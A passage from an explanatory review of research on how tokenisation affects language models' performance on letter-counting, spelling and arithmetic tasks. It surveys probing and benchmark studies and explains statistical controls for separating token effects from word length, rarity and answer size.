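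The team also trained linear probes to read each digit of the sum from the model's internal vector at the equals sign, just before the answer. In models with whole-number answers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, though least clearly when the question also used whole numbers. In models with digit answers, they could read only the units digit, which came next, and did little better on the others than the 10% expected from guessing. This pattern held however the question was tokenised.

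The design nearly guarantees this result, because a model that writes the whole sum as one symbol needs every digit of the sum before writing it. The result shows when each model computes the digits, but gives little evidence about which model will be more accurate.

In the normal order, the hundreds digit comes first and can depend on a carry from the other columns, so a model has to look ahead. In models with digit answers, the probes could then read some of the later digits. They read the second digit 29% of the time when the question used digit tokens and 69% when it used whole-number tokens. For the third digit, the figures were 13% and 56%. The input tokens therefore did shape the models' internal vectors in this case. The accuracies in the normal order fit the output view better than those in the main experiment did, because both conditions with digit answers reached 100%.

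In Zheng and colleagues' re-encoding experiment, regrouping only the digits of the question nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic, which is another reason not to neglect how the input is tokenised.

A crossed design could settle what the spaces in the pointer-following task do. The models would share a vocabulary of 1,389 entries: all 676 letter pairs, the same pairs with a space in front, 26 letters, ten digits and a plain space. This vocabulary can spell a word such as " gn4ap" in each of the three ways suggested earlier for re-encoding (canonical, space separated and single characters). The question and the answer could each use any of the three, which gives nine conditions, or 90 models with ten seeds per condition. All nine are necessary because the model reads its own answer to find the next word, so the answer's tokens also serve as input.

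### Where knowledge of letters comes from

Earlier studies found that a token's embedding vector holds information about its letters, although the model never receives the letters. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small models under controlled conditions to find the source of this information. They trained their main model, which had 12 layers, on about 13 billion tokens of web text using nanoGPT, an open program for training models like GPT-2. They then trained probes to predict from a token's embedding vector whether the token contained a given letter.

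A long token is more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do well just by recognising long tokens. To prevent this, they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. They also balanced the tokens so that guessing gives 50%. Matching lengths lowered the probe's accuracy for GPT-J, which Kaushal and Mahowald had studied, from 88.0% to 84.0%.

Sato and Sasano built a tokeniser that cuts every word into groups of three letters, to separate the effects of spelling from those of BPE's merge rules. It turns " enterprise" into [_ent, erp, ris, e]. They compared it with ordinary BPE on tokens of up to three letters.

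| Tokeniser | Tokens with a leading space | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of three letters | 50.1% | 80.3% |
| BPE | 75.3% | 86.2% |

With fixed groups, the probe learned nothing about the letters in tokens that begin a word, but a good deal about the letters in other tokens. Sato and Sasano attribute this to English spelling, which limits which letters can follow one another within a word, so earlier pieces give clues to the letters in later ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the probe learned nothing about the first piece's letters from the pieces after it, which spelling also restricts.

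They attribute the 25-point gain from BPE on tokens with a leading space to the merge rules, but the two tokenisers also have different vocabularies, so this comparison alone is not decisive. In a cleaner second experiment, they replaced every letter of the training text with a random one, which removed all spelling and meaning, and split the result with a BPE-style tokeniser whose merge rules they had shuffled. The probe still scored 62.4%. The score fell to 50.1% when they swapped each token for a random one of the same length, keeping any leading space, so the information must have come from the merge rules.

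Merge rules can give a model information about the letters in its tokens, because they determine where token boundaries fall. If a tokeniser joins "b" and "c" early, a boundary seldom separates them, so tokens that end in "b" are rarely followed by tokens that start with "c". The model can learn this pattern from which tokens tend to follow which.

In the BPE model, the probe was 11 points less accurate on tokens with a leading space. This matters for the pointer-following lists, where the same letter pair has a leading space at the start of a word and none at the end. A model may encode less information about the spelling of " ap" than of "ap", which would make the two harder to match.

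Links between spelling and meaning also help the probe. When Sato and Sasano gave every token a fixed random spelling, which removed those links but kept the text's grammar and sense, the probe's accuracy over the whole vocabulary fell from 66.7% to 53.8%.

### When character skills appear

A model whose token vectors hold information about letters may still be unable to use it. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained models on 19 text-editing tasks and tracked their accuracy during training. Seven tasks used whole words, such as removing every second word, and twelve mostly used letters, such as deleting every "r" or writing each word backwards. The models had eight layers and ten million parameters, not counting their vocabulary vectors, and differed only in their tokeniser and vocabulary.

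The vocabularies had between 256 and 32,768 entries, and all the multi-letter tokens in a vocabulary were the same length (four, six or eight characters). Sentences were random sequences of these invented words. If an edit broke a word, the tokeniser split what was left into single characters, so the model had to learn which letters each token contained.

The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly, and the rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. The number of training steps before the rise was roughly proportional to

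√(vocabulary size × characters per token)

Going from 256 entries to 32,768 multiplies the vocabulary by 128, so the rise would come about eleven times later.

Part of this delay may have nothing to do with letters. The sentences drew words evenly from the vocabulary, so at a given training step a model with 32,768 entries had trained on each word far less often than a model with 256. In a second experiment, Cosma and colleagues added a small module of about one million parameters that gave each token access to its own characters. Accuracy on the letter tasks then rose early, and at about the same time for every vocabulary, even though the larger vocabularies still gave less practice per word. This suggests that the delay came mainly from the models' lack of access to letters.

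On Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenisers, the plain model did not learn the letters of its tokens at all during training, while the model with the module improved substantially.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested a simpler skill, telling real words from invented ones. They trained Llama-style models of three sizes on ten million words, with a character-level and a BPE version of each size. For each real word, such as "sending", they built an invented one, such as "monding", and counted the model as correct if it gave the real word a higher probability after a space. They tested 1,000 common words and 1,000 rare words separately. They also tested grammar by checking whether the models preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one. Guessing gives 50% on all three tests.

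| Model size | Common words, characters | Common words, BPE | Rare words, characters | Rare words, BPE | Grammar, characters | Grammar, BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 97.6% | 70.9% | 83.0% | 58.4% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Medium | 98.9% | 79.5% | 90.2% | 63.2% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Large | 99.0% | 83.6% | 93.3% | 68.6% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

The character models were much better with words, and the BPE models were better at grammar. Parameter count does not explain either result. The smallest character model, with half a million parameters, beat the largest BPE model, with 30 million, on common words. The medium BPE model, with 7.8 million, beat the largest character model, with 21.9 million, on grammar.

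The scoring may exaggerate the gap on words. It averages a word's improbability over its tokens, and when BPE splits the two words in a pair into different numbers of tokens, the invented word usually has more. The character models do not have this problem because both words in a pair always have the same number of characters. A BPE version of GPT-2 did worse than chance on common words, which suggests that the score can favour invented words. When the words appeared in suitable sentences, the three BPE models chose the real common word 87% to 93% of the time, so the isolated test understated their vocabulary.

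### Imitating subword tokens in a byte model

A subword tokeniser simultaneously shortens the text, enlarges the vocabulary, marks boundaries and makes the model predict several letters together. To separate these effects, Gigant and colleagues started with a byte model of 1.7 billion parameters and added imitations of them one at a time. They trained each model on English web text for 100,000 steps and compared the models in bits per byte.

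Training on more text for the same computation helped a great deal. For the first 50,000 steps, one model summed the vectors of every four bytes into one, so it covered four times as much text as the baseline. It then switched to ordinary byte training and soon overtook the baseline.

Marking the boundaries of Llama 3's tokens in the byte sequence also helped. While the marks were present, those at the end of each token helped most, because they reveal something about the next byte. For example, every space comes right after the end of a token. Marks at the start of each token do not reveal future bytes. Models trained with start marks still did better after the marks were removed, but models trained with end marks did not.

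The other imitations helped little. An extra 71 million parameters of vocabulary-like vectors gave a small gain, and counting positions in tokens instead of bytes helped less than the boundary marks did. Training the model to predict a whole subword at once gave worse results than training it to predict one byte at a time, which is consistent with Baeumel and colleagues' argument that larger output tokens are harder to learn.

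The throughput result matters for tests of letters because a byte model that trails a subword model at equal computation may only have read less text. Gigant and colleagues measured general prediction, not character tasks, and they tested each effect separately, so their experiments do not show how the effects combine.

### Whether measuring a tokeniser can replace training

Training many models is expensive, so it would help to have a measure of the tokeniser that predicts how a model will perform. Meister's *TokEval* study, the source of several measures in the section on inspecting tokens, finds some that predict performance. Lopardo and colleagues calculated many of their measures with the same software but find no reliable predictor.

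| | Meister | Lopardo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 46 tokenisers, each in a model of 1.27 billion parameters | 159 models from three collections, from 130 million parameters to over a billion |
| Vocabulary | About 128,000 in nearly every case | From 259 to about 250,000 |
| Main outcome | Bits per byte | Accuracy on benchmarks in nine languages |
| Strongest correlation | −0.80 | 0.27 |

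Meister's strongest predictor, Rényi efficiency, measures how evenly a tokeniser uses its vocabulary. Models whose tokenisers had higher values tended to need fewer bits per byte on the 31 languages in the training data. This is a rank correlation across 29 tokenisers.

The two studies disagree less than their headline claims suggest, because they mostly predict different things. In Meister's main comparison, Rényi efficiency had no significant correlation with accuracy on any task either. Only three of the 14 measures correlated significantly with accuracy, and Meister traces two of those correlations to other design choices. One of the two measures is the share of code elements whose ends fall on token boundaries, which resembles the share of intact units. It correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on short programming problems, but Meister attributes this to how the tokenisers handle line breaks.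 The third measure, how hard a token is to predict from the two before it, correlated at 0.48 with accuracy on a multilingual grammar test, but the correlation was no longer significant when Meister calculated the measure on other text.

Lopardo and colleagues also combined results across model sizes, languages and collections of models, which exposes correlations that hold in only one setting. Their new measure of how naturally tokens divide words correlated at −0.85 with English performance in the TokSuite models, the opposite of the direction they expected. In the models they trained themselves, it showed no consistent relationship with performance. Nobody has yet tested whether Meister's correlation of −0.80 holds in a second collection.

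Meister recommends these measures for ruling out poor tokenisers, not for choosing among good ones. A formula fitted to the other tokenisers predicted that Llama 3's tokeniser would rank first of 40 on bits per byte, but it ranked 21st.

Lopardo and colleagues also checked whether the TokSuite models that did well on spelling tasks did well in general. Apart from one Farsi test of 40 items, the correlations were weak or not significant. A tokeniser that suits letter tasks is therefore not necessarily better overall, and a general benchmark cannot replace the character task an experimenter wants to study.

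### How far a small model stands for a large one

A matched experiment can show that token boundaries affect learning in small models, but the size of the effect may be quite different in a model thousands of times larger. Several of these studies contain evidence that it changes with scale. Gigant and colleagues found that extra vocabulary-like vectors helped a model with 68 million parameters more than one with 1.7 billion. Using a probe, Sato and Sasano found more letter information in GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, than in their own model (84.0% against 66.7%).

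Training models of several sizes can help estimate whether the gap between tokenisers closes with scale. In Bunzeck and Zarrieß's results, the gap on common words shrank from 27 points to 15 as the models grew, but the character models were already near 100%, so only the BPE models had room to improve. On rare words, where neither had reached the limit, the gap was 25 points for both the small and the large models. Results from three small sizes can therefore support different conclusions about a large model, depending on whether the test uses common or rare words.

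Models trained on a single task also differ from large language models in how they learn. Baeumel and colleagues trained their models on 51 million problems drawn from only 500,500 possible sums, so even the rarest sums appeared about 50 times each. A large language model learns addition from scattered examples in ordinary text, and it may write out its steps before answering. Baeumel and colleagues state that they cannot predict how large the effect would be in practice.

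The safest way to use a small matched model is to find a mechanism in it, predict where that mechanism should appear, and test the prediction on the large model with separators or re-encoding. For instance, if small models match letter pairs badly when only one copy has a leading space, removing that difference should raise the large model's accuracy.

Converting a large model to a new tokeniser is a compromise between the two approaches. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that its developers converted from subword tokens to bytes by replacing its vocabulary and vectors and training it further. The converted model kept most of its abilities and could now operate on characters directly, but it processed text more slowly and lost some of its knowledge about characters. For a matched comparison, the original model would need the same extra training on the same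 text, because otherwise the two models differ in training as well as in tokeniser.

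## Separating tokenisation from length, familiarity and answer size

Most experimenters work with finished models, so they often compare test items instead of tokenisers, asking whether a model does worse on strings that its tokeniser cuts into more pieces. Such strings usually differ in other ways too. Long words need more tokens than short ones, and rare words need more than common words of the same length, because BPE keeps common strings whole. Long words also have room for more copies of a letter, so the correct answers in letter-counting tasks tend to be larger. If accuracy falls as the number of tokens rises, word length, rarity or answer size could be the cause.

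Suppose a model counts letters correctly in 90% of short words and 60% of long words, and the number of tokens makes no difference at all. An experimenter tests 100 one-token words and 100 three-token words:

| Words | Short | Long | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 80 | 20 | 84% |
| Three tokens | 20 | 80 | 66% |

The 18-point gap comes entirely from length. It would disappear if the experimenter compared only words of the same length.

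### Letter tasks in CharBench

Uzan and Pinter used *CharBench* to measure how much tokenisation matters for letter tasks. They drew over 10,000 words from a large text collection, balanced across lengths from four to ten letters. They asked seven models four kinds of question about these words. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and newer models have since replaced them all.

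| Question | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48% | 66% |
| Where does a letter first occur, counting from 0? | e in "cheese": 2 | 44% | 65% |
| Where does it last occur, counting from 0? | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32% | 63% |

For each model, they calculated the correlation between correctness and several properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that one quantity always falls in step as the other rises. These are the averages over the seven models for the first question, how often a letter occurs:

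| Property | Correlation with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| True count | −0.307 |
| Word length | −0.209 |
| Characters per token | −0.136 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation associated with a property, is about 9% for the true count and 0.2% for the number of tokens. Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenisation is only weakly linked to success at counting.

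The link between accuracy and the true count may partly reflect biases in the models' guesses. The models tended to undercount, which makes them more likely to be right on words with few copies of the letter. When asked for the letter's last occurrence, they tended to name a position too far along the word. GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B were therefore more often right when the true position was late, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.30. The size of the answer can make a task look easier or harder, depending on which answers a model tends to give.

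The correlation with the number of tokens is also hard to interpret, because each calculation uses one property at a time. Longer words have more tokens, which lowers the correlation. Among words of equal length, though, more tokens means shorter tokens, which might help a model to find the letters. The two effects could cancel. A partial correlation estimates the relationship between correctness (c) and tokens (t) with length (l) held fixed:

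r(c, t | l) = (r_ct − r_cl × r_tl) / √[(1 − r_cl²)(1 − r_tl²)]

The averages from the table are r_ct = −0.048 and r_cl = −0.209. If the correlation between tokens and length, r_tl, were 0.5, the partial correlation between counting and tokens, controlling for length, would be 0.0565 / 0.847, or about +0.07. If r_tl were 0.23, it would be zero. So the number of tokens probably had little effect on counting in these models, but the direction of that effect is uncertain.

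*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tests models on the New York Times Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which the solver gets seven letters and must find English words that use only those letters and include a particular one. Over 2,007 words, the models' success at finding a word had a partial correlation of −0.446 with its length, controlling for token count, and of −0.110 with its token count, controlling for length. Token count made a difference only for words of five or six letters. Part of the length effect may come from rarity, since long words are usually rarer than short ones.

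In *CharBench*, locating a letter gave a different result. GPT-4o's errors were most closely linked to the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.245 for the first occurrence and −0.259 for the last. To give a position, the model must recall where the letter falls in the token, and a longer token has more positions to confuse. Long tokens occur only in long words, but GPT-4o's correlations with word length were weaker, at −0.136 and −0.180, so word length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mistral 7B showed almost no link with token length for the last occurrence, but it answered only 16% of those questions correctly, so it had little room to do worse.

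### English words against random strings

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for tokenisation. They gave eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, six tasks on strings, such as deciding whether a string reads the same backwards. For five of the tasks, they paired English dictionary words with random letter strings of the same length. The English strings averaged 3.169 characters per token, and the random strings averaged 1.892.

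Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons between the two kinds of string and found a significant difference in 25, after correcting for the number of tests. The models did better on random strings in 23 of the 25. The researchers attribute this to tokenisation, because a random string reaches the model in smaller pieces that hide fewer of its letters.

Their main evidence comes from a task that asks how many characters a string has in total. With no solved examples and no reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. The correct answer is the word's length, so longer words have larger answers as well as more tokens, and no analysis of this task can separate length from answer size.

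English words became harder as the number of tokens rose, which also runs against the proposed explanation. If smaller pieces help, a word of a given length should be easier when the tokeniser cuts it into more of them. Either the extra tokens hurt or the longer words were harder for another reason.

Larni and colleagues also compared English and random strings with the same number of tokens, and models still did better on the random strings in every group that contained both. If the number of tokens explained the gap, it should have closed. But the English strings were probably longer, since at the average number of letters per token, six tokens hold about 19 letters of English and only 11 random letters. The models therefore had to count many more letters in English, and this difference in length alone could explain the gap within each group.

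Length cannot explain why random strings were easier overall, because the English words and random strings had matching lengths. They still differed in token size and familiarity, so either or both could be the reason. An experimenter could separate the two on these open models by re-encoding the English words in tokens as short as those of the random strings, with a calibration task to measure how much unfamiliar tokens reduce performance. Without any new runs, an experimenter could also compare the existing results for ten-letter English words that have two, three and four tokens. If the words with more tokens did better, this would support the tokenisation account.

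The individual errors do not settle the question either. Gemma 4 31B counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has ten and is tokenised as [unde, cl, ared]. Larni and colleagues found that nearly all such off-by-one errors on English words involved tokens of several characters. But most English tokens have several characters, so errors would usually involve them whatever the cause. Models also did not always do better on random strings. With four solved examples, Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model, gave the right length for 75.5% of English words and 64.0% of random strings.

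When models reasoned before answering (thinking mode), accuracy on English words fell from 100% for one token to 75% for six or more, about half the fall without reasoning. The improvement is not due to reasoning alone, because Qwen3.5 ran only without reasoning and two other models ran only with it.

Comparisons within one model are cleaner, but their results are mixed. With four solved examples, reasoning raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy on the length of English words from 96.5% to 100%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. Gemma 4 31B scored the same with and without reasoning on four of the six tasks. Its average logged reasoning-token count was zero on every task, so the reasoning may never have run.

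### Counting whole items

A list-counting task separates tokens from letters altogether, because the model counts items. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models the same bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. With Qwen's tokeniser, a list of eleven common words took eleven tokens, while a list of eleven random strings took 49.

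All seven models counted the random lists more accurately than the lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the random lists had about four times as many tokens. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on 92% of the random lists and 70% of the lists of common words. As Ait Hou and colleagues note, random strings are also more distinctive than common words, which may make them easier to keep apart. The result rules out the simple idea that splitting items into more tokens leads to more errors on this task, but it does not rule out every effect of tokenisation.

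The errors depended strongly on the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on every list of ten common words but on only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal vectors that recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. When prompted to list the items before giving the number, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B both reached 98% or more. The models seem to have lost the count between the internal vectors and the answer, a stage that input tokenisation does not directly affect.

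*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) removes the tokenisation problem from a counting task. Five models counted how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, and Venkatesh checked that the ten words made exactly ten tokens for each model. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B still answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

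Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words corrected Llama 3.2 3B's answer. Separators can therefore raise accuracy even when the tokens already match the units. Agreement among several separators is good evidence for a tokenisation problem only if the original tokens did not match the units, so the experimenter needs to check that before running the control.

Each condition in this experiment has very little data. Venkatesh ran every prompt ten times but always took the most probable token at each step, so the ten answers were identical and count as one observation. Ten observations would require ten different lists.

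### Letter tasks on current models

The best-known letter question is how many r's "strawberry" contains. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026), ChatGPT's official account announced on 28 April 2026 that it could now answer correctly, but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry". The two words are almost the same length and both contain three r's, so neither length nor answer size is likely to explain the failure. ChatGPT may have learned the answer to this question without becoming better at counting. Uzan and Pinter had suspected something similar, because counting a letter was by far the easiest of their four tasks.

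*Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, was still finding p's in the word "Google". Screenshots of such errors show that they can happen, but not how often, because people post the failures and ignore the correct answers.

Models do better in systematic tests. In Tuck and Verma's word puzzles, none of the models, from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, used a letter outside the permitted seven in its final list. At their best settings, GPT-5-mini found 68% of the valid words, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 57% and Qwen3 32B found 23%. In Larni and colleagues' tests, every model with at least 20 billion parameters correctly said whether a string contained a given letter at least 96% of the time when given four solved examples.

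The only task that none of their models could do was to copy out the text between two numbered character positions in a document of several hundred words. With four solved examples, the best score was 6.75%, by GPT-OSS 20B, which scored 7.4% without examples. A model has to count accurately over thousands of characters to find the right text, so this result gives little information about token boundaries in particular.

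These systematic results cover small and medium-sized models. GPT-5.4 scored above 97% on Long and colleagues' letter-string analogies, which suggests that larger models with reasoning do much better, but those strings had spaces between the letters. Anyone who needs a current hosted model's accuracy on unspaced strings should measure it directly, on words other than "strawberry".

### Choosing items that separate the causes

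The best time to separate length from answer size is before the experiment. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a letter-counting test that crosses word lengths of six to nine letters with true counts of one, two and three. This gives 12 combinations of 66 items each, or 792 items. Every length appears equally often with every count, so a word's length does not help to guess the count.

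Like length, the number of repeated letters in a word is a clue to the right count, because a word with many repeats is more likely to contain three copies of the letter in question. In an earlier version of the test, which controlled only for length, the number of repeated letters alone predicted the right count 59% of the time. The final version uses only words whose length exceeds their number of different letters by exactly two. "Eleven" and "coffee" both qualify, with six letters of which four are different. The right answer can still be three (the e's in "eleven"), two (the f's in "coffee") or one (the c in "coffee").

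After this change, the number of repeated letters predicted the count only 27% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common answers. The set of letters in a word still predicted it 40% of the time, so a small clue remained. Any experimenter can run this check by measuring how well simple rules that ignore the question predict the answer.

To study the effect of tokenisation, the experimenter adds it as another dimension of the grid. Half the items in each cell would have the task's units intact, or the letter in question in a short token, and the other half would not. Some cells may be empty, because few long words are single tokens and few short common words are split into many. Those lengths have to be left out, or the comparison will again mix the effects of length and tokenisation.

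### A regression over the items

When a balanced grid is impossible, a regression can adjust for the differences. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the usual choice is a logistic regression, which models the probability p of a correct answer:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × answer + b₃ × log frequency + b₄ × intact

"Length" is the number of characters, "answer" is the correct answer, "log frequency" is the logarithm of how often the string occurs in a large text collection, and "intact" is the share of the item's units that are intact. The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p). The program estimates the coefficients b₀ to b₄ from all items together, so b₄ describes the effect of intact units among items of the same length, answer and frequency.

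If b₄ is 0.7, changing an item's units from all broken to all intact multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.7, or about 2. For a model that would get 60% of such items right with broken units, the odds rise from 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to about 3, which is an accuracy of about 75%.

Several details can change the result:

- **Answers as categories.** A single coefficient for the answer assumes that accuracy rises or falls steadily as the answer grows. Qwen 2.5 32B's jump from 100% on ten items to 5% on eleven breaks this assumption, so the regression should have a separate term for each possible answer.
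- **A suitable measure of tokens.** In letter counting, where few units are ever intact, the length of the token that holds the letter, or the word's characters per token, can replace "intact".
- **Repeated words.** If the test asks several questions about one word, the answers are not independent. The regression should include a term for each word or group its errors by word.

The regression cannot separate the effects of variables that always vary together. If the other variables predict a share R² of the variation in "intact", the standard error of its coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²). With R² = 0.9, this factor is about 3.2, so the experimenter needs ten times as many items to get the same precision as with R² = 0. In the string-length task, the answer equals the length, so R² between the two is 1 and no number of items can separate their effects.

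Using several models can help, because their tokenisers often split the same word differently. A regression with a term for each word and a term for each model compares each word with itself, which removes the effects of its length, frequency and answer that are the same for every model. The regression can then test whether a word is easier for the models that receive its units intact than for those that don't. This assumes that the same words would otherwise be difficult for all the models, which is more plausible for models of the same size and generation.

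### A paired test for each control

A control condition such as adding separators usually runs on the same items as the original test, so length, rarity and answer size are the same on both sides. The analysis should keep the items paired. Suppose a model answers 200 items with and without separators:

| | Right without separators | Wrong without separators |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with separators** | 108 | 30 |
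| **Wrong with separators** | 12 | 50 |

Accuracy is 60% without separators and 69% with them. The 158 items on which both versions gave the same result contain no information about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 42. If separators made no difference, each of these items would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the split would be close to 21 and 21. The test statistic, with b = 30 and c = 12, is

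χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (18 − 1)² / 42 = 6.9

Subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. If separators made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and would be at least 6.9, the value here, about 0.9% of the time.

Ignoring the pairing and comparing 69% with 60% as if they came from two separate groups of 200 items gives a statistic of about 3.5, which is below the significance threshold. Larni and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare models and reasoning modes on the same items, but had to use an unpaired test to compare English with random strings, because those are different items even when their lengths match.

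If b + c is below about 25, the experimenter should calculate the exact probability instead. If six answers change, all in the same direction, the probability is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%. With five it is 6.3%, so a control must change at least six answers for its effect to be significant at the 5% level.

Testing many conditions raises the risk of a false alarm. Among 197 comparisons with no real differences, about ten would pass the 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Larni and colleagues applied, divides 5% by the number of tests. If the example above were one of six tests (three models with two separators each), the threshold would be 0.83%, and the example's probability of 0.87% would be slightly too high to pass.

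The experimenter should also report the size of the effect. With n items, the difference in accuracy is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

This gives a gain of 9 points with a standard error of 3.2, and a 95% interval from about 3 to 15 points.

### Claiming that a control had no effect

A small test can easily miss a real effect of tokenisation, so a non-significant result does not show that there was none. To claim that a control made no difference, the experimenter must choose, before seeing the results, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The experimenter can then make the claim if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. This equivalence test has at most about a 5% chance of declaring no difference when the true difference is as large as the margin.

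Suppose the margin is 5 points, and the separators fix 16 of 200 items and break 14. The gain is 1 point, the standard error is 2.7 points, and the 90% interval runs from about −3.5 to 5.5 points. The upper end is outside the margin, so the test is inconclusive. With 800 items and the same proportions, 64 fixed and 56 broken, the interval narrows to between −1.3 and 3.3. The experimenter can then say that the separators changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

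The right margin depends on the claim. If a model gets 40% of items right and the experimenter attributes the other 60% to poor reasoning, a 5-point tokenisation effect would hardly matter, but if two models differ by 6 points, the same effect could account for nearly all the difference. The margin also means little if scores in both conditions are near the floor.

### Reading the results together

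Each control rules out different explanations, so the pattern across them is more informative than any single result.

| Pattern of results | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
| Separators at the edges of units raise accuracy, the same marks at existing cuts do not, and intact items do better in the regression | Token boundaries cause part of the failure |
| Marks at existing cuts raise accuracy just as much | The marks help in some other way, such as making the items easier to tell apart |
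| Broken items do worse, but the difference disappears in the regression | Length, rarity or the size of the answer |
| New boundaries change accuracy by less than the margin, and the model does the basic operation well by itself | The model has trouble combining steps |
| New boundaries change accuracy by less than the margin, and the model fails the basic operation even on intact units | The model cannot do the operation reliably |
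| Accuracy is near zero in every condition | The experiment cannot distinguish the causes |

A model might gain 10 points from separators and still fail on half of the items. Token boundaries would then explain the 10-point gain, and something else would explain the remaining failures.

### What to report

Readers can check for a tokenisation problem only if a paper describes the tokens, and few papers do. Baeumel and colleagues (see the section on matched models) surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 (9.2%) stated how the models they tested tokenise numbers. Another 83 (69%) compared models that split numbers into single digits with models that split them into groups of digits, without mentioning the difference. Of the rest, 20 tested only one type of model without explaining why, and six used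 models with undisclosed tokenisers.

The survey searched for papers with words such as "math" and "number" in their titles, so it may have missed some. Baeumel and colleagues also say they cannot estimate how much the omission affected any particular result. They recommend that papers state the tokenisation of the relevant text as routinely as they state a model's size and training data, and that papers group models by tokenisation when comparing them.

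For a task on characters, a full report would include:

- the exact model version, the tokeniser, the date, and whether the model could reason or use tools;
- the task units, the share that were intact for each model, and a few items printed with their token boundaries;
- the number of items at each length and each correct answer, and accuracy for each answer separately;
- the number of different prompts, not counting identical reruns;
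- for each control, the number of items that it fixed and the number that it broke, with an interval for the difference;
- the margin for "no effect", and when the experimenter chose it;
- all the controls that the experimenter ran, including those that changed nothing.

Publishing the individual items and answers is better still. Another researcher could then recount the tokens, add a variable to the regression, or compare ten-letter words of two, three and four tokens, without rerunning the models.
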